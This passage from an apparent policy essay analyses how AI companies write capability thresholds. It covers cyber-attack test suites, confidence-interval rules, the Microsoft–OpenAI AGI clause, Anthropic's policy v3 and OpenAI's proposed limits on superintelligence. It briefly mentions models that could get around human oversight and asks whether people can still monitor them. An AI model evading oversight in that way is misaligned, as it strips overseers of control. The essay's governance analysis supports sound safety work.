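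General wording can go out of date too. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company admitted that "many models already" gave the significant help described in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, if the threshold was read literally. Anthropic instead judged the model by what it had meant, and it rewrote the threshold the following month. Because the policy didn't specify a test, the company only had to explain what it had meant, not why it was setting aside a result.

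A fixed test with an expiry date avoids the worst problems of both approaches. Anterola and colleagues use three conditions for a good indicator, taken from SaferAI researchers: the best models do not already score near the maximum, independent groups have repeated the results, and the test bears directly on the feared harm. The company could check X against these conditions every six months. Once X fails one of them, a low score no longer counts as evidence of safety, and the company has to find a better test or assume that the model can cause the harm.

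### The harness, the budget and the humans

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 98.6% with another, so a threshold based on a test score means little unless it also describes the set-up. Results also depend on the amount of computing. Anterola and colleagues discuss TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A company that tests with a small token budget may therefore miss an ability that a patient attacker could bring out.

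"Matches humans" is just as incomplete. In the Atari tests, the same agent could be far above a games tester and far below the record holder. The second addition fixes both sides of the comparison:

> Testers allow 100 million tokens for each network. They test with both a standard harness and the best harness available to customers, and count the higher score. The threshold is 40%, the success rate of professional security testers who worked without AI in 2026 and had three days for each attempt.

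The company freezes the human score because security testers in 2028 will probably use AI. If it compared models with those testers, better AI would raise the threshold that AI has to reach. *Responsible Scaling*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes a similar objection to an early Anthropic proposal to compare AI misuse with the risk of misuse without AI. The review recommends an absolute limit because the comparison could shift over time and was already very uncertain.

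A good baseline takes a lot of work. If five professionals attempt each of the 20 networks, that is 100 attempts and 300 working days. Human parity is also a convenient threshold rather than a natural one. People can attempt only a few break-ins a month, whereas a model that succeeds a tenth of the time could be set on 1,000 companies at once and get into about 100 of them. A cautious company might therefore choose 10%, but the example keeps 40% because the original sentence required a match with humans.

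### Unclear results and expected abilities

Suppose a model breaks into 6 of the 20 networks. Its score of 30% is below the line, but 20 attempts are few. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 54%, so the model's true success rate could easily be above 40%. The next addition says what to do in such a case:

> The company acts as if the model has crossed the line unless the whole 95% confidence interval is below 40%.

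The table shows which results would settle the matter, for suites of two sizes.

| Conclusion | Networks broken into, out of 20 | Networks broken into, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line | 0 to 3 | 0 to 30 |
| Uncertain, so treated as crossed | 4 to 12 | 31 to 50 |
| Above the line | 13 to 20 | 51 to 100 |

Without such a rule, a company can choose how to treat the middle row after it has seen the result. Anthropic's policy once required the company to show that a model was below a threshold, but now a tentative overall judgement is enough. Under the stricter rule, the company must add safeguards when the result is uncertain. A model with a true success rate of 20%, half the threshold, would break into at least four of 20 networks 59% of the time and get safeguards it may not need. With 100 networks, the chance of a false alarm falls below 1%. This gives the company a good reason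 to pay for a larger test, whereas a small test would work in its favour if the rule required proof of danger.

A company also has to choose between abilities it has observed and abilities it expects. Waiting for a test result is simple and outsiders can check it, but the safeguards may take longer to build than the model takes to arrive. Acting on forecasts gives more time, but when Anthropic did so for automated research in November 2026, it was unclear which of its duties had begun. The example separates the two:

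> If the company thinks the threshold will more likely than not be crossed within six months, it publishes that forecast and starts preparing the safeguards. Restrictions on the model itself depend on test results.

Competitors will learn something from published forecasts, and a reluctant company can always put the chance at 49%. But publishing them at least lets people check later whether events the company gave a 49% chance happened much more often than that.

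### One company's line or a common one

In April 2026 two companies had models with similar hacking skills but treated them differently under their policies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole TLO attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the result did not trigger any requirements under its policy. Anterola and colleagues use this case to argue for harmonised thresholds, meaning a common minimum that all companies measure the same way and any company can make stricter for itself.

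Their method for misuse begins with expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The harm that AI adds is

$$\Delta H = s\sum_j \left(N_j P_j h_j - N^0_j P^0_j h^0_j\right)$$

N, P and h are those three quantities for attack type j when attackers have the model, and the versions marked 0 are their values without it. The factor s depends on who can use the model. It is 1 if anyone can buy access, lower if the company vets its customers, and possibly higher if anyone can download the weights.

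Suppose a type of fraud has a million attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $1,000 of damage per success, for a total of $10 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1.2 million and the success rate to 1.5%, the damage is $18 million, so the model adds $8 million. If vetting users cuts that added damage by 95%, the model adds only $400,000. The same model can therefore be above or below a harm-based threshold depending on how the company releases it.

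Anterola and colleagues estimate from their own assumptions that open access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber damage a year. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the open-access level. These figures are very rough, because many of the inputs are guesses and the estimate leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI, even though most of the damage comes from common frauds such as phishing, where defenders use AI too.

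They sensibly base their lowest cyber threshold on completing the whole TLO attack, not on the dollar figures. A model crosses it by succeeding once, with a fixed harness, 100 million tokens per attempt and a number of attempts chosen beforehand. No model had completed the attack before 2026. The choice of score matters because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed an average of 22 steps and differed only in how many full attacks they completed.

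Their rule lets a single lucky success decide the result, which it was meant to prevent. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the standard method they name, any success is enough to meet that requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval that starts at 0.25%. A model is therefore more likely to cross the line if it gets more attempts. One that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Requiring the interval to start above 5% would keep a single success from being enough. Mythos Preview would then cross the line, but GPT-5.5 would not, because its interval starts at about 3%.

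The method gives no usable threshold for biology. Researchers can compare a model of cyber risk with records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there are almost no records to compare a biological model with. Anterola and colleagues also found no biological test that meets their conditions for an indicator and covers every stage from planning to release. They would like to set the threshold at a doubling of the chance of success, with the increase coming in the hardest practical stages, and they identify the expert estimates needed to set it.

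For automated AI research, the aim was to find a line that the leading companies had already accepted in effect. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal pace of progress, which over a year gives one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal pace for several months. If "several" means three, this also gives one extra year, because three months at that pace produce 15 months of normal progress. OpenAI's version was chosen as the common minimum because a company reaches it later. On Anthropic's capability index, Anthropic's models had improved 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend in the months up to Mythos Preview, so they had not crossed OpenAI's threshold.

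The two lines are less alike than this calculation suggests. A company that kept up 2.7 times the normal pace for two years would gain more than three extra years of progress and never cross the common line. A minimum that every company can accept will tend to sit near the position of the least cautious one. It would still have helped in April 2026, when one of the two companies had no cyber line at all. The example therefore includes a common minimum:

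> An outside institute keeps suite X and tests every participating developer's models in the same way. The 40% line applies to all of the developers, and any of them may set a lower one for itself.

Using a common test would have prevented GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview from being treated differently. But if that test has a flaw, every company will miss the same thing.

### Who decides: the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

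For several years, a lot of money depended on who could declare that AI had reached a milestone. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its largest investor. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition describes an aim reasonably well, but two companies could argue for years about whether a product met it.

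Willison (2026) traces the clause's later wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to press reports, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition would have been easier to apply, because profits are much easier to check than intelligence, but it was a very poor measure of AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising with a mediocre chatbot, or build a brilliant system and lose money on it.

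In October 2025 the companies changed who decides whether AGI has been reached. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel did so. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would now last until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would use.

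The panel apparently never had to decide anything. In April 2026 the companies signed new terms, under which OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is dead. The companies had first tried a measurable definition, then a better judge, and finally removed the consequences. Five months later OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived, but under the published terms the payments did not depend on whether he was right.

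An expert panel that waits for a company's announcement would suit a safety threshold less well, because the incentives are reversed. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the risk was a false announcement, which a panel can reject. A company usually loses by declaring that its model is dangerous, so the risk is that it stays silent and the panel has nothing to review.

Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports has a related weakness, because it is compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models. GovAI calls this a very high bar and says that for the time being Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The reviewer also publishes an opinion, whereas OpenAI's panel could have blocked a declaration. The example makes outside review automatic:

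> The company's head of safety decides within 14 days of the test. An independent reviewer receives every result, including those the company considers harmless, and publishes its own conclusion. If the two disagree, the company follows the stricter view until its board publishes reasons for overruling it.

External review prevents a stalemate between executives and keeps the company from staying silent. But it exposes commercial secrets to outsiders and slows the decision, and qualified reviewers are scarce. Anthropic has said that no well-established organisations exist for broader review. GovAI replies that a promise to use such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

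### The cost of declaring a crossing

So far, nothing happens when a model crosses the threshold. The obvious remedy is to add a severe consequence, such as halting development until the model is safe. Anthropic's policy implied such a halt until version 3.0 removed it in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) why he had pushed for the change for about a year.

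Karnofsky's argument is partly about honesty. Anthropic knew that declaring one of its upper thresholds met could force it to stop while competitors continued. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

A simple calculation shows how the pressure works. Let D be the cost to the company of declaring a crossing, q the chance that outsiders will discover a crossing it has not declared, and L its loss if they do. A company that cares only about money will declare when

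$$D < qL$$

Suppose a company that declares its model has passed a threshold must halt, at a cost of $10 billion. If being caught hiding the result would cost $20 billion and the chance of discovery is 10%, staying silent costs $2 billion on average, so it is cheaper than declaring. Declaring becomes cheaper if it leads only to $1 billion of extra safeguards. The company will also declare, even though it has to halt, if outside reviewers raise the chance of discovery to 60%, because silence then costs $12 billion on average. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports better inspection as well as milder consequences.

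Another of his reasons for dropping the pause is that the old targets were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without stopping or nearly stopping development. He thinks targets help when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, because a public goal supported by the leadership got many teams with other priorities to cooperate. For the much harder security goals, he saw a choice between small improvements and efforts that were unlikely to succeed.

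He also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade others to stop. A company may go through a long period when it can no longer show that the risk is low but has no convincing evidence that it is high. Anthropic had been in this position on the risk from biological weapons for more than nine months when he wrote. He thinks that if it had paused, competitors would have treated the pause as an opportunity and the public might have seen it as a false alarm.

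A critic can answer that thresholds exist to connect safeguards with danger, and that a company that chooses goals because it can achieve them may achieve them all and still be unsafe. Anthropic partly accepts this. Its policy still lists the stronger measures, but as recommendations for the whole industry, while the company itself tries to meet the more modest goals in a public roadmap. Karnofsky also grants that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and embarrass those that do too little.

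GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative". Its main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a report will cause less alarm than breaking a promise to pause. It also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. It thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

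On reflection GovAI came to a more favourable view. It had never thought a pause likely, and the promise to pause had always had an exception. In the first version of the policy the exception covered only an extreme emergency. The second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic therefore had three options. It could pause, it could use the exception and argue that its model added little risk, or it could change the policy openly. GovAI preferred the third, because it would rather a company admitted its limits than kept a promise in its policy and broke it when it applied. It also welcomed the new risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company.

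GovAI seems right about the pause but too generous about what replaced it. Version 3.0 greatly reduced the burden of declaring a crossing, but it did much less to raise the chance that someone would discover an undeclared one, because it requires outside review only in rare cases.

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that no particular incident had led to the delay. The delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company without a binding promise may still pause. But nobody could have counted on it, and six weeks is far less than the years he thought the hardest security goals might take.

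The example needs a consequence that a company can afford to admit to, with a stronger one if it does too little:

> From the day of the decision, only vetted customers may use the model, and the company monitors all use of it. If the safeguards listed in the policy are not working within six months, the company withdraws the model and does not release a stronger one until they are.

Under this clause, Anthropic would have had a stated duty when Mythos Preview completed the TLO attack. The first step might be too weak for a very dangerous model, and the second brings back some of the pressure that Karnofsky described. In its current policy, Anthropic similarly suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

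### The next level and the record of changes

Once a model has crossed the line on X, the clause has nothing more to measure. If the company starts to write the next threshold then, it will do so with a finished model waiting for release. Anthropic's old policy referred to stronger protections known as ASL-4 that, according to GovAI, it never clearly defined. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about OpenAI's Critical level for biology, which OpenAI had not yet turned into published tests. The next addition sets a deadline:

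> Before any of its models scores 20% on X, the company publishes the next threshold, with a test and a list of safeguards.

A company may well write the wrong threshold. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-copying models turned out to describe an ability that did not call for the protections attached to it. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has specified safeguards only for the next level of ability, because it considers planning further ahead "overly rigid". Planning one level ahead is a fair compromise. It also helps to test for the next level when raising a model's protections, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required, to confirm that the model does not need even stronger ones.

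Any clause this detailed will need corrections, which brings in the final addition:

> The company logs every change to this threshold and the reason for it. For six months after a change, it reports results under both the old wording and the new.

In 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons and later judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new version. Reporting results under both the old and new wording would have shown whether the model had crossed the old version, and given early evidence on whether the revision was only a clarification, as the company claimed. The extra reporting would be tedious, and the company would have to publish results for half a year under wording it considers mistaken.

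Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable, which makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. He wants people to judge each change on its merits. That is a fair request, but they can only do this if they know what difference the change makes, which a log with both results would show.

### State laws, the European code and OpenAI's call for limits

Anterola and colleagues point out that California's Senate Bill 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a common standard. A company that adopted the whole example clause would therefore have many more duties it could be punished for neglecting than a company that made vague promises. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, which leaves its more ambitious policy voluntary. Singer and colleagues list the required level of detail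 among the choices California still has to make as it puts the law into practice, and the incentive to be vague is a good reason to require a lot of detail.

The European code of practice, with its measurable risk levels, covers part of the example clause's first and second additions and most of the addition about the next level, but each company still chooses where to set its levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* answers both the European rules and California's law. It covers models released to the public and, in some cases where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight, models used only inside the company. The example clause applies from the first test, which matters for hacking because a model can do damage before its release.

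In September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises the company's proposal for relying on measurements that do not exist yet. A federal centre would develop them later with the companies it is supposed to measure. Several duties depend on the term "severe risk", which the proposal does not define. The institute warns that Congress could cancel state laws at once and then wait years for federal rules that work.

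On 30 November OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the example does. The limits would apply to every company, which answers Karnofsky's objection to one company pausing alone.

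The proposal leaves much of the rest unspecified. Constantin notes that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The parts OpenAI did specify also have problems. OpenAI proposes to measure progress by how well a model predicts text, but the first threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Prediction loss does not measure that, and two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how easy they are to monitor. The human baseline also moves, so if people become more capable mainly by using AI, each improvement in AI could justify a higher limit on AI.
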